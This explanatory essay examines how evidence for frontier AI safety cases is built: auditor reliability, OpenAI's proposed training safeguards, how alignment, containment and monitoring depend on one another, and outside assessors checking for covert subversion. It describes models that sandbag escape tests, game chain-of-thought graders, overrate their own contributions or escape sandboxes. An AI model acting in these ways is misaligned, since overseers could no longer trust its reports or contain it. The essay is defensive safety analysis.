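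People can verify a report of misbehavior. If an auditor reports that a model used someone's credentials, for example, an engineer can check the access records. An empty report is harder to interpret, because an unreliable auditor may report nothing even when the model misbehaves. This is especially likely if the auditor is a version of the same model or learned from the same data, because the two may then overlook the same things.

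A developer can find out how strong a piece of evidence an empty report is by planting known misbehaviour. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a model misbehaves in some serious way, and the auditor finds 45 of 50 planted examples. If it is equally good at finding natural misbehaviour, an empty report lowers the chance to about 4 per cent. If it would find only 40 per cent of natural cases, because they are subtler than the planted ones, the chance is still about 20 per cent. The similarity between planted and natural misbehaviour is thus another warranting fact, and evidence for it should come from outside the auditor's own reports.

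The same issue arises when models rate their own contributions. Anthropic says its own models made the ratings for the research automation index it published in September 2026. The index could show the same figure if the models led less of the research than it indicates but overrated their part in it. Researchers who know the projects could rate a random sample without seeing the models' ratings. Their judgements might also be wrong, but would be less likely to be wrong in the same way.

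### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new capabilities bring unexpected complexity.

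The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three kinds of safeguard in the proposal:

- *Alignment training* is meant to produce a model that doesn't attempt harmful actions. Developers should avoid rewarding cheating, use AI agents and human reviewers to find faulty training tasks, and track how often the model recognises tests, with limits that block further progress.
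- *Containment* is meant to stop the model from reaching anything it could harm. Developers should isolate it in *sandboxes*, closed computing environments, and use saved versions of the models in training to look for ways out.
- *Monitoring* is meant to catch harmful actions in time. An alert should reach a person on call and be able to pause the run automatically. Developers should store records of the model's activity in a form that nobody can alter.

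The proposal covers training but not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI also wants several senior managers to review each safety case, any of whom could veto the run. If a model turns out to be misaligned, developers should be able to trace where they have used it to generate data or grade other models. This precaution is sensible because a misaligned model that graded its successor could have affected both the successor's behaviour and the evidence about it.

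OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents the company's safeguards as layers that reduce dependence on any one of them. If one fails, another may still prevent the harm. This resembles an argument with separate lines of support. The strength of such an argument depends on whether those lines can fail together.

The evidence for one safeguard often depends on another, even though the three safeguards work in different ways. A wall around a computer network doesn't depend on the model's intentions, and a well-aligned model would be harmless even without the wall.

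For example, OpenAI tests containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their isolation or communicate with agents they should have no contact with. If they fail, the sandbox may be secure, or it may be insecure and the models didn't really try. The claim that the sandbox is secure therefore depends partly on the claim that the models really tried.

OpenAI could use an older model that it understands better, but a weaker model may miss an exit that a stronger one would find. Using human attackers would avoid relying on the models' motives, though people may be less skilled than the strongest models. Planting a known weakness would help OpenAI check whether the models find and report it, but a model that recognised the test might report that weakness and not others.

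Developers use monitoring to check whether alignment training has produced a well-behaved model, but training can also affect how well monitoring works. If an automatic grader has access to the chain of thought, training may teach the model to write reasoning that the grader scores highly, which is why OpenAI wants to keep the chain of thought hidden from graders. OpenAI also found, in its study of monitorability, that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. So training meant to make the model safer could make its remaining faults harder to detect.

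The monitors also rely on AI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that examine a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A fault that many of its models share could then affect the monitored model, the investigators and the defences around them.

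Monitoring also depends on containment, because a model that gets out of its sandbox may act where it isn't monitored. In a July 2026 evaluation, isolation failed even though OpenAI had assumed it would hold, and the company concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

An invented example shows how much dependence between safeguards could matter. Suppose alignment, containment and monitoring each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, and serious harm occurs only if all three fail. If they are independent, the chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Now suppose containment fails 40 per cent of the time when the model is misaligned, because misaligned models tested the sandbox poorly, and monitoring fails half the time when the other two have failed. The chance of harm is then 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5, or one in 50. Containment and monitoring could still each fail only 10 per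 cent of the time overall, so studying each safeguard separately would not reveal the difference.

A safety case could avoid some of the circularity by following the order in which OpenAI relies on its safeguards. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, the company relies more on alignment. In a safety case, developers would first establish that containment and monitoring are good enough even for a misaligned model, then use them to gather evidence about alignment, and only then rely on alignment. This works only if the first-stage evidence does not assume that the models that helped produce it were well behaved.

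### Four claims for outside assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not give them the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

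One of the four is Apollo Research, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, which they call subversion, and whether OpenAI would notice. Their work concerns four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during use inside the company.
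- People could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Much of the evidence for the claims about tests and internal use depends on the claim about detection. If models attempted subversion and nobody could detect the reasoning behind it, the tests and the records of internal use might still look clean. So even many clean records do little to support the claim about detection. Assessors can test that claim separately by training a model to attempt subversion and seeing whether the monitors catch it.

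The claim about incentives can be checked against evidence outside this group of records. OpenAI has promised to show the assessors part of the training data and rewards, so they can look for tasks that rewarded a model for deceiving its grader. They can do this without trusting anything the model writes, but they have to recognise such an incentive when they see one, and a model might develop the behaviour in a way the training records don't reveal. Goodfire, another of the organisations, will analyse what happens inside the models, which could provide evidence that depends less on what the models write.

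The assessors still depend on OpenAI for access. Apollo plans to publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.
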